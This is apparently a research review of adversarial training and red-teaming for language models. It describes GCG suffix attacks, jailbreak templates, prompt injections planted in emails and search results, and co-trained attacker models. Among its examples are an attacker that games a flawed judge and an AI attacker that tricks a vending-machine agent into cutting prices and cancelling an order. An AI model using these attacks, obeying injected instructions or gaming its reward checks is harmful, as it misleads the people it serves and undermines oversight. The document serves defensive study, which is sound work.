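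A direct test of attacker diversity would collect equal numbers of attacks from a uniform group and a mixed one, check the labels in the same way, and train one copy of the same model on each set. People from neither group would then attack both copies. Expertise, language and background would need separate comparisons, since a group can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another. None of the experiments described so far did this, so they provide no direct evidence that attacks from a more diverse group produce a more robust model.

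Wu and colleagues' data simulate attacker diversity with requests that a language model wrote while playing invented characters, such as a politician who writes formally or a criminal with technical knowledge. The wording and harmful aims varied by character, but all the requests came from one model with eight billion parameters, so any kind of attack the model could not produce would be missing whichever character it played.

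Differences between raters also affect which answers count as failures. Five members of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' team labeled chatbot answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three people judging each answer. All three agreed on 72.6% of the answers. The three men each called between 374 and 404 of their 600 answers safe, while the two women called 300 and 351 safe. Five raters are far too few to support conclusions about men and women, and they did not all label the same answers. But if a project trains only on answers its raters call unsafe, changing the raters could change which failures it fixes.

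## Experiments on model size and computing power

Developers can also put more computing power into the loop by running more rounds or starting from a larger model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested both, using models of which the largest was about a thousand times the size of the smallest.

The attackers in these experiments were programs that search for a short string of text, usually gibberish, that changes a model's answer when added to an input. Automation let the researchers run up to 60 rounds with their main attack, three times as many as in the longest study with human writers. But every attack in the training data used the same basic idea, so the study measures how well models learn to withstand one kind of search. It provides little evidence about how well they would withstand the arguments, disguises and misleading questions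 that a person might invent.

### Models, tasks and attacks

The ten language models in the Pythia family have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. All ten first learned from the same general text, called pretraining data, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. The researchers also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are more capable, but less is public about their training.

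In six of the tasks, a model chooses between two labels. Four of these involve recognizing spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and picking the less harmful of two. The other two are simple puzzles in which the model decides whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, which only Qwen2.5 models did, the model replies to a harmful request, which it should refuse.

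Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong after an attack. If they had included inputs the model already got wrong, a weak model's ordinary mistakes would have counted as successful attacks.

The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of an input. It uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change at each step, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. BEAST, a weaker attack, builds a string without those calculations. The simplest attack tries random tokens until it succeeds.

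### Larger models without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length puzzle. Among the Qwen2.5 models, greater size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness but not with spam.

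This does not conflict with newer models' gains on Adversarial NLI, because that benchmark is a fixed list of old attacks, whereas GCG searches for new failures in each model it attacks.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack. These were chat versions that had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe larger models learn more from each example in such training. The comparison cannot rule out other explanations, since writing a reply differs from choosing a label in many ways.

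### What repeated rounds achieved

The researchers ran adversarial training only on the classification tasks. In each round, the program starts from 200 training examples, searches for attacks on the current version of the model, and adds the results to a pool of attacks from all rounds. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest ordinary. Once the pool holds more than 800 attacks, the sampling favors recent ones and ones that worked well. The search gets longer, from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 by the end, because weak attacks soon stop working.

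The researchers wanted to spend similar amounts of computing power on each model, so they ran 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and five for the largest.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The improvement also held against a 128-step version of GCG, twice as long as any search used in training.

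After five rounds, the pool contained only 1,000 attacked examples. Such fast progress suggests that the strings, though all different, exploit weaknesses that the same repair can largely fix. Within this narrow threat model, the failures seem to form a large family, as the optimistic reading requires.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment with human attackers. This may be because the programs only attach a string to an ordinary input, so the training data keep their usual mix of subjects, whereas the human attackers' questions had a different mix.

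Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computing power on a larger model, and the total used was higher. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but the advantage did not grow.

### Whether the repairs worked against other attacks

Howe and colleagues next tested models on attacks absent from their training, which had used only GCG strings at the end of the input. Models of every size became much more robust to BEAST, which also adds its text at the end. This robustness rose in proportion to their robustness to GCG and was still rising when training stopped.

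The researchers then moved GCG's adversarial string to a point 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the moved string when classifying spam but not on the harder task of judging which conversation was less harmful.

When the string came at the front, no model of any size was reliably robust. The researchers ran this test only once per model because the search takes much more computation with the string at the front, so the exact rates are uncertain. Results on other tasks were similar.

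This failure is strong evidence for the patching reading. The attack used the same program and differed only in where the string appeared, yet dozens of rounds of training gave no reliable protection. Perhaps the models had partly learned to ignore strange text near the end of an input rather than anywhere. That would resemble BERT's shortcut with passive sentences in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. However, nobody examined what the models had learned, and training on strings in many positions might have solved the problem.

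The results for the slightly moved string are more encouraging, because they suggest that a repair works against a wider range of attacks in a larger model. Howe and colleagues suggest that models larger than theirs might also resist strings at the front. Their results don't test this, and even their 12-billion-parameter model failed against such strings.

Training on random strings, a weak attack, gave limited protection against GCG, a strong one. GCG's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models gained from learning to detect strange endings in inputs, while large models needed harder examples to improve.

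Repairs to image classifiers also cover some changes to an attack but not others. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) retrained a classifier on photographs, half of which had a faint pattern of colored polygons laid over them. The retrained versions also handled polygons that differed in number of sides, density or angle. With five-sided polygons, for example, the attack success rate was 39% for the original classifier and below 16% for every retrained version. But the protection did not extend to new colors.

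### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing power

A low attack success rate applies only to attackers with a certain amount of computing power. Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeeded smoothly more often as attackers ran longer searches, even after adversarial training. They therefore asked how much more computing power an attacker would need each time the defender used more.

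They set a target of 2% attack success on the spam task. For each Pythia model, they plotted the compute (number of arithmetic operations) an attacker needs per input to reach this target against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means that whenever the defender doubles its training compute, the attacker must double its own compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time.

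The slope was below 1 for every model. If it were 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in the defender's compute would only multiply the compute needed for a 2% attack success rate by ten. An attacker who also used a hundred times more compute would then have ten times what they needed, and would succeed more often than before. For a model of fixed size, attackers therefore gain when both sides increase their compute by the same factor. Their advantage was larger when the string was in a position not used in training.

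The slope describes how the attacker's and defender's compute grow, and it does not imply that attacks take little compute. A defender runs adversarial training once, while an attacker has to spend compute on every input. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker would need to try about 50 inputs on average to succeed once.

Larger models may still shift the advantage to the defender. For the same amount of computing power used on defense, a larger model takes more computing power to attack, partly because every step of the search has to run that model. A defender who moves to a larger model while continuing adversarial training could therefore increase the computing power an attacker needs faster than the defender's own use grows. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility if the trend continues. It also depends on attackers still using the same kind of search.

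### How the cost of defense grows with size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to measure how the computing power needed for defense grows. Canale registered the method and decision rule before examining the results, and so could not adjust the analysis to produce a preferred answer.

The main analysis covers eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on the spam task. For each, Canale estimated how much compute adversarial training took before 128-step GCG succeeded on no more than 10% of inputs. The estimate includes the compute used to search for attacks to train on. The model also had to stay below the 10% limit at the next test and keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs within two points of its starting value.

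The compute required for defense grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about 4 times as much compute (2.6 to 6 times). It needs about 60% fewer training examples, but each one takes more compute to find and learn from.

Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute. The compute for adversarial training therefore shrinks relative to pretraining as models grow. In Canale's data, it fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

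These figures support the idea that size could change the balance between attackers and defenders. A 128-step attack takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, while the adversarial training needed to hold the attack's success rate at 10% takes only about four times as much. This comparison leaves out pretraining, which takes far more compute than adversarial training. If developers would build the larger model anyway, the additional robustness requires little extra compute. If they built it only to be more robust, the compute they need would rise about as fast as the attacker's.

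The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. Smaller models trained for more rounds, and their attacks became stronger more slowly, which probably inflated their costs and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models trained for the same number of rounds, but their data give an estimate of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is too low. There is also weak evidence that costs rise faster among the larger models. If they do, the exponent would underestimate the cost of defending much larger ones.

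On the other tasks that Canale analyzed, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49. All these estimates apply only when the training attack and the test attack are both GCG. After training on random strings, no model reached the 10% target against GCG, so there is no exponent for that case. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. Broad robustness would require resisting held-out attacks, and nobody has measured how the computing power needed for that grows with model size.

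Larger models also learn more from each example when developers use them to detect harmful content. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labeled examples to get halfway from chance to its best possible performance, while the largest needed about 240. Each model's error leveled off as the number of examples grew, but larger models leveled off at a lower error. The experiment did not involve adversarial training, but it shows that a larger model can reduce error that more data cannot.

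### Cheap attacks on chat models

GCG takes a lot of compute, and someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can try something simpler. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks by how much compute each used before succeeding on half of 200 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, a set of ready-made jailbreak templates, and a language model that rewrites failed requests. Each attack had up to ten steps per request.

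The table shows results for two Qwen2.5 chat models, with compute in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | Compute to reach 50%, 0.5B model | Compute to reach 50%, 7B model | Success after ten steps, 0.5B model | Success after ten steps, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

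GCG took 20 times as much compute on the larger model, while templates took only 2.8 times as much. Much of the increase for GCG is because each step takes more compute on a larger model. The compute totals for all three attacks also include a separate model that judges every answer. This judge stays the same size whichever model is under attack, so including it makes the increase look smaller for attacks that use less compute. The judge's compute doesn't affect the success rates, which also show that size gave little protection against low-compute attacks.

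These results weaken the case that larger models will favor defenders. A defender gains little from increasing the compute GCG needs if templates still work. Attackers can also run the GCG search on a small model and use the resulting strings on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a newer 8-billion-parameter one, the strings worked on the larger model for 15% of requests. Further search on the small model brought little improvement, so copying strings this way took little compute but had limited success.

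Safety training could also help against one attack and hurt against another. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received further safety training on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. The success rate was lower in the further-trained version for the rewriting attack (75%, down from 98%) and for templates (83%, down from 86%), but higher for GCG (67%, up from 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the rise to the difference between natural language and the strings that GCG finds. That explains why the training might not help against GCG, but not why it would make the model more vulnerable. Because they compared only one pair of models, some other effect of the additional training could be responsible.

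Later training for other purposes seems to have undone part of the earlier protection in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of its training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model learned from example answers, 67% after it was trained on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after it was trained on tasks with checkable solutions.

The study used only three sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and no attack designed to defeat a particular defense. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how today's largest commercial models would perform.

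### More data in image recognition

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against color changes, blur, artistic renderings, polygon patterns and other alterations. Classifiers with ten times as much training data had an average attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. After the researchers separated the two effects, ten times as much data reduced the rate by only about 0.5 points, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 12.5.

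The choice of training images also seemed to matter. The most robust classifier was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and it slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many. These were existing models that differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The images were also ordinary ones, so the result is weak evidence about what training on more adversarial examples would achieve.

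In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) scaled up adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the set of small color images that Shirali and colleagues also used. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly. Their best classifier trained on 500 million images, nearly all computer-generated, and still got about 26% of the attacked test images wrong. They predicted from the trend across more than 200 combinations of model and dataset that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

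Part of this limit comes from faulty test images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier and misclassified many of them too. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look like something else. A classifier that gave the "correct" label for these images would disagree with what people see.

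Adversarial training also makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, an effect that Howe and colleagues did not find in their text classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *VanillaBench* (2026), robust classifiers labeled 82 to 94% of ordinary images correctly, while a classifier without adversarial training reached 99.4%. The robust classifiers labeled 27 to 64% of attacked images correctly.

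Text classifiers with attack success rates below 5% look much more robust than image classifiers, perhaps partly because the attacks differ. A program can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, whereas GCG has to replace whole tokens and could change only ten. A better search program for text might find many failures that GCG missed, even in models that had already gone through dozens of rounds.

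## Experiments with automated attackers that keep training alongside the model

Campaigns with human writers end when money or patience runs out, and even the longest stopped after twenty rounds. Automated attackers can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing power. But the GCG attacker in Howe and colleagues' experiments searched the same way every round, so it could only reveal failures that this kind of search reaches. A language model trained as an attacker can change its approach when an old one stops working. If many rounds against an adapting attacker make models broadly robust, experiments with this kind of attacker should show the effect.

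### How the loop works

Most of these loops use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The attacker is given a goal, such as getting an answer to a harmful request, and writes a prompt. The defender, the model developers want to protect, replies. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply is harmful. If it is, the attacker gets a reward; otherwise the defender does. Both models then train on the results, which is why researchers call the process co-training. The defender also receives harmless requests and loses reward for refusing them.

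In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that in an idealized version of this contest, the defender gives only safe replies at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The judge scores unsafe replies below zero and refusals at exactly zero, so the defender can guarantee itself an average of at least zero by always refusing. If any prompt produced an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the average below zero. The proof assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, that the attacker could write any prompt and that the judge is always right.

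### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run the largest published loop of this kind, described in the GPT-Red paper. Its first author, Eric Wallace, also led the twenty-round study with human writers. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an attacker, using about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a released model. Most of the attacks are prompt injections against AI agents.

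The researchers made their scenarios by converting ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, reading email, calling a software function or editing code. The program pauses the defending agent mid-task and lets GPT-Red rewrite something an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of one email. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the threat model. The defender has to resist the attack and still finish its original task.

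GPT-Red trained against a pool of OpenAI models because attackers trained against only one model often became narrow. In one run with nine defender models that stayed fixed, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the others. The attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

Smaller experiments, with a small GPT-5 model as the defender, help show what the changing attacker contributes. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Over the same period, the defender's robustness on held-out prompt injection tests rose almost steadily. This suggests the defender was doing more than patching, though the attacker's success rate alone would fit the patching reading. Wallace and colleagues repeated the training with two attackers that never changed, one of which could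 test draft attacks on the defender. In both cases the defender improved more slowly and ended up less robust.

Training only the attacker also worked badly. The attacker got better at beating the defender it trained against but worse at beating others, although the paper gives no figures for this. With co-training, later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, so they had not simply adapted to the latest one.

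### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked the attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and excluded coding agents from this training. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case.

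Other tests gave much better results. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. Another class of attack imitates the model's reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. Resistance to a difficult set of these attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reported in its announcement of the work that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than in a document or web page.

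The failure rate therefore ranges from 0.05% to nearly 50%, depending on which attacks the researchers choose. The higher figures come from attacks selected for their strength and from unfamiliar tasks, so they are better evidence about broad robustness. They still show considerable transfer, particularly to coding agents, since GPT-5.6 had not trained on attacks of this kind against such agents. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways and several models between them had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

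GPT-Red also wrote most of the held-out attacks, so these tests would miss any kind of attack it cannot produce. It had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks that seek harmful content. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Co-training compared with fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, is small enough to allow closer comparisons. A single model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the result as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, gave harmful answers to four sets of adversarial prompts. One copy was trained only as a defender, on fixed attacks, and another was co-trained in both roles. Both were also trained on ordinary conversations to keep them helpful.

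| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Co-training's advantage was largest on WildJailbreak, which had also supplied the plain requests that the attacker learned to rewrite. On DAN, a separate collection of jailbreaks, co-training gave an advantage only when Liu and colleagues left the ordinary conversations out of training (4.0% against 12.2%), but both models then became much less helpful in general conversation. Co-training also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage.

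The DAN result looks even weaker in papers on rival methods. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut the rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 39.3% to only 36.6%, and *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports one from 32.7% to 32.3%. The last two papers took their numbers from other groups, whose versions of the method may have differed. All three papers report a large improvement on WildJailbreak.

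Co-training produced more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks by tactic. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while the co-trained attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time.

Attack programs that adapt to the finished model still succeeded after Self-RedTeam training. PAIR, which revises a single prompt until it works, succeeded against the 14B model on 10.8% of requests, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, succeeded on 66%, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, and it produced a much smaller proportional reduction against the multi-message attack.

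### Why attackers lose variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft encountered the loss of variety that Liu and colleagues thought co-training avoided. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The attacker makes several attempts at each request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Against the stronger of two attackers, a Qwen2.5-7B defender's rate of harmful answers fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN.

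The researchers suspect that the defender did poorly on DAN because it had trained against too few kinds of attack. Their attackers tended to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers tried two ways to make the attacker's choice of words less predictable. One made the attacks slightly more varied but reduced the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the new attacks mostly put the old idea in a different setting. The other made almost no difference. Both trials used a fixed defender, so they cannot show whether updating the defender would have kept the attacks varied.

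Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, made that comparison with a similar training method. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. In one run the defender trained after every second iteration, and in another it stayed the same. Tava measured how much the attacks for the same request differed from one another in meaning. After 12 iterations, the attacker facing the trained defender had kept 89% of the variety it had before training, and the attacker facing the unchanged defender had kept 50%. After 24 iterations, the figures were 55% and 52%.

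Updating the defender therefore delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. Researchers who stopped the experiment after 12 iterations would have concluded that co-training preserves variety, which may partly explain why Liu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Bullwinkel and colleagues.

Tava traces the problem to rewarding the attacker only for success. Even in the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. Training made similar attacks more common, and these went on to succeed more often than the rest. By the end of the co-trained run, more than 80% of attacks opened with the same four words. Each condition had only one run, and the two attackers already differed in variety before the defender's first update could have affected them. The defender's updates were also small, so training it more heavily might have forced the attacker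 to change more.

If this explanation is right, running such a loop longer can make discovery worse, which could violate the discovery condition in Majumdar and Chavan's theorem.

Rewarding attackers for variety helps make them more effective. Yu and colleagues classified attacks by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gave the attacker a bonus for using combinations that were rare among its earlier successes. They compared the result with MAGIC, an earlier co-training method without this bonus. Against four models not used in training, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 33.5% of requests before training, 43.9% after 150 steps and 14.3% after 300. With the bonus, the success rate after 300 steps was 67.7%.

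The defenders improved as well. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that wasn't part of the training loop, succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on 75.0% of requests before training, 54.7% after MAGIC and 42.8% after DACE. DACE also trains the defender on old attacks, favoring those that still seem dangerous. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.88%, which is good evidence that the defenders retained what they had learned.

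But the grid contains only single messages, and X-Teaming's longer conversations still broke the DACE model on 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9% before training. A request counted as broken if any of ten strategies worked. A bonus for variety steers the attacker toward the kinds of attack that researchers thought to list, and that list may leave out whole families of failures.

### When a falling success rate is misleading

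A defender's training score rises when the attacker succeeds less often, whether because the defender has become robust or because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe how a single attacker and defender can settle on one strategy, after which neither learns much. They therefore train four attackers and four defenders, regularly replacing the weakest with altered copies or combinations of stronger ones.

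Their work is mainly about finding security flaws in software, but they also used the method to train a guard, a separate model that screens a chatbot's conversations. They tested it on all 1,725 items in WildGuardTest, none of which came from the attackers in the loop. The table shows how often harmful content got through, according to two judges, and how often the system refused safe prompts from another test.

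| Guard | Harmful, judged by WildGuard | Harmful, judged by Llama Guard 3 | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained on fixed examples | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Four attackers and four defenders | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.8% |

Training a single attacker and defender together was only about one point better than training on fixed examples. Most of the further gain came from using several attackers and defenders, since a simpler version with the same numbers of each let through 5.9% of attacks, measured with WildGuard. The rest came from scoring each model against others that had faced the same opponents and requests. The results support OpenAI's decision to use a pool of defenders, though Pahwa and colleagues also varied the number of attackers.

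The experiment does not show that the attackers had to keep learning, because Pahwa and colleagues compared learning and unchanging attackers only on software. In that comparison, their defender correctly classified 64.8% of code changes in unfamiliar applications after co-training and 60.8% after training against an unchanging attacker, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A natural way to check whether co-training has become too narrow is to test the defender on attacks from outside the training loop. Fixed collections such as WildGuardTest are easy to use, but they contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that another co-trained defender reduced attack success by 68.3% and 52.6% on two outside collections. Programs such as X-Teaming are a harder test because they can adapt to the finished defender. It also helps to test the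 attacker on models it has never attacked before, as Yu and colleagues did. If it can no longer break other models, its low success rate against its own defender is poor evidence that the defender is robust.

### When the judge is wrong

None of these checks will reveal a problem with the judge. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender is not trained to avoid it. The final test will also miss it if researchers use the same judge there. Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge that their jailbreak training inherits the blind spots of the classifier that supplied its rewards.

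A judge can also wrongly flag failures, and attackers learn to exploit this. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the defender was instructed never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker had learned in training that the automatic check would count Chinese characters as a violation, so it prompted the defender to reply in Chinese. The attacker received its reward even though the defender had done nothing harmful.

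Such errors may be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at assessing replies to adversarial attacks. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers the judges were trained on. The judges considerably overstated how often attacks succeeded, compared with human checks. Many published success rates may therefore be too high, although a judge that overcounts successes overall can still miss particular kinds of harm.

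The simplest precaution is to test with a different judge from the one used in training. Pahwa and colleagues' table gives scores from two judges, neither of them used in training, and the scores differ by no more than about a point. Liu and colleagues likewise found improvements when GPT-4o or HarmBench's classifier judged replies to adaptive attacks. But agreement between judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, and language models trained on similar data may well make some of the same ones.

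A program can often check directly whether a prompt injection succeeded, for example by testing whether an agent revealed a secret number. The Chinese example shows that even these checks need careful design. For jailbreaks, no program can reliably decide whether a long answer would help someone do harm, so the best remaining check is for people to read a sample of the answers.

### Whether machines find the failures that people find

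GPT-Red finds more successful attacks than people do when someone else has set up the scenario. OpenAI recreated the public contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios the human contestants had faced. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, which had no special training and could not try drafts on the defender, did about as well as the people.

It is hard to compare human and automated attackers fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract many inexperienced people, who lower the human average, and that programs often make far more attempts. But GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory. After practicing in a simulation, it persuaded the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

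This change is recent. A review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people broke one defense 51.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a combination of automated attacks. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 professional testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them.

Despite GPT-Red's higher success rate, people may think of situations or classes of attack that it did not try, as Wallace and colleagues note. GPT-Red received a goal and a fixed place to put its attack, whereas a human attacker can choose both and may notice a weakness that no scenario includes.

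The most relevant evidence comes from replaying the human contestants' old attacks against GPT-5.6. None of them worked, and the one apparent success was a grading error. Training that relied heavily on machine-written attacks thus seems to have covered all of a large set of human-written ones. But the contestants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. The replay shows that OpenAI has fixed the failures people had already found, which is easier than withstanding people who are looking for new ones.

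OpenAI still uses both human and automated attackers. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it describes testing by experts and outside groups, along with more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

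## Evidence from people attacking safety filters and released models

Companies and governments now pay experts to attack finished systems for weeks at a time, because replaying old attacks cannot reveal new failures. They usually measure how many hours or attempts the experts need to find a failure.

### Two early campaigns

The earliest campaigns tested small filters and are now mostly of historical interest. In 2019, for example, Dinan and colleagues retrained a filter for offensive messages over three rounds.

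In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety group Redwood Research had a language model continue short story excerpts by one sentence. The group trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured, and timed the people trying to fool it. A missed injury stood in for a catastrophic mistake by a more powerful system.

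The three rounds used different sources of attacks. Contractors wrote the examples by hand in round one, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, paraphrased successful ones in round two. In round three, contractors used a tool that suggested edits likely to mislead the classifier. The researchers removed one ordinary example for each attack they added to the training data. Every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 examples, so a larger dataset cannot explain the results.

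Contractors working without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure before the three rounds and 44 minutes afterwards. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The comparison without the tool used a small sample, so the true increase could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold.

Testing on ordinary text would not have revealed this improvement. Among 100,033 new story continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the classifier missed only two or three of those. The misses were few partly because Ziegler and colleagues set the filter so strictly that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

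Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Most of its remaining failures therefore predated the retraining, unlike those that the repair to BERT introduced in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each version for severity, without knowing which version each had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves with the same tool, they found more severe failures. They attribute this partly to having searched differently from the contractors, so the milder failures may be due as much to the contractors' habits as to the classifier.

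Three rounds roughly doubled the effort needed to find a failure but did not eliminate failures. In the test, the contractors used methods that had also produced training data, so the experiment did not include a held-out attack.

### Anthropic's filters

Separate classifiers now guard some released chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned to them partly because retraining the chatbot itself had given disappointing results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments in which training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in other settings, such as when the training attacks used ordinary text and the new ones used code, as we would expect if the patching reading is right.

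In their system, one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. A language model writes most of the training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Programs then translate, reword and disguise the examples, and an automated attacker adds more. The team also adjusted the classifiers when it noticed weaknesses during development. Adversarial data collection is therefore only one part of their method.

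The main concern is universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Someone trying to build a chemical weapon, for instance, would need reliable answers to many questions.

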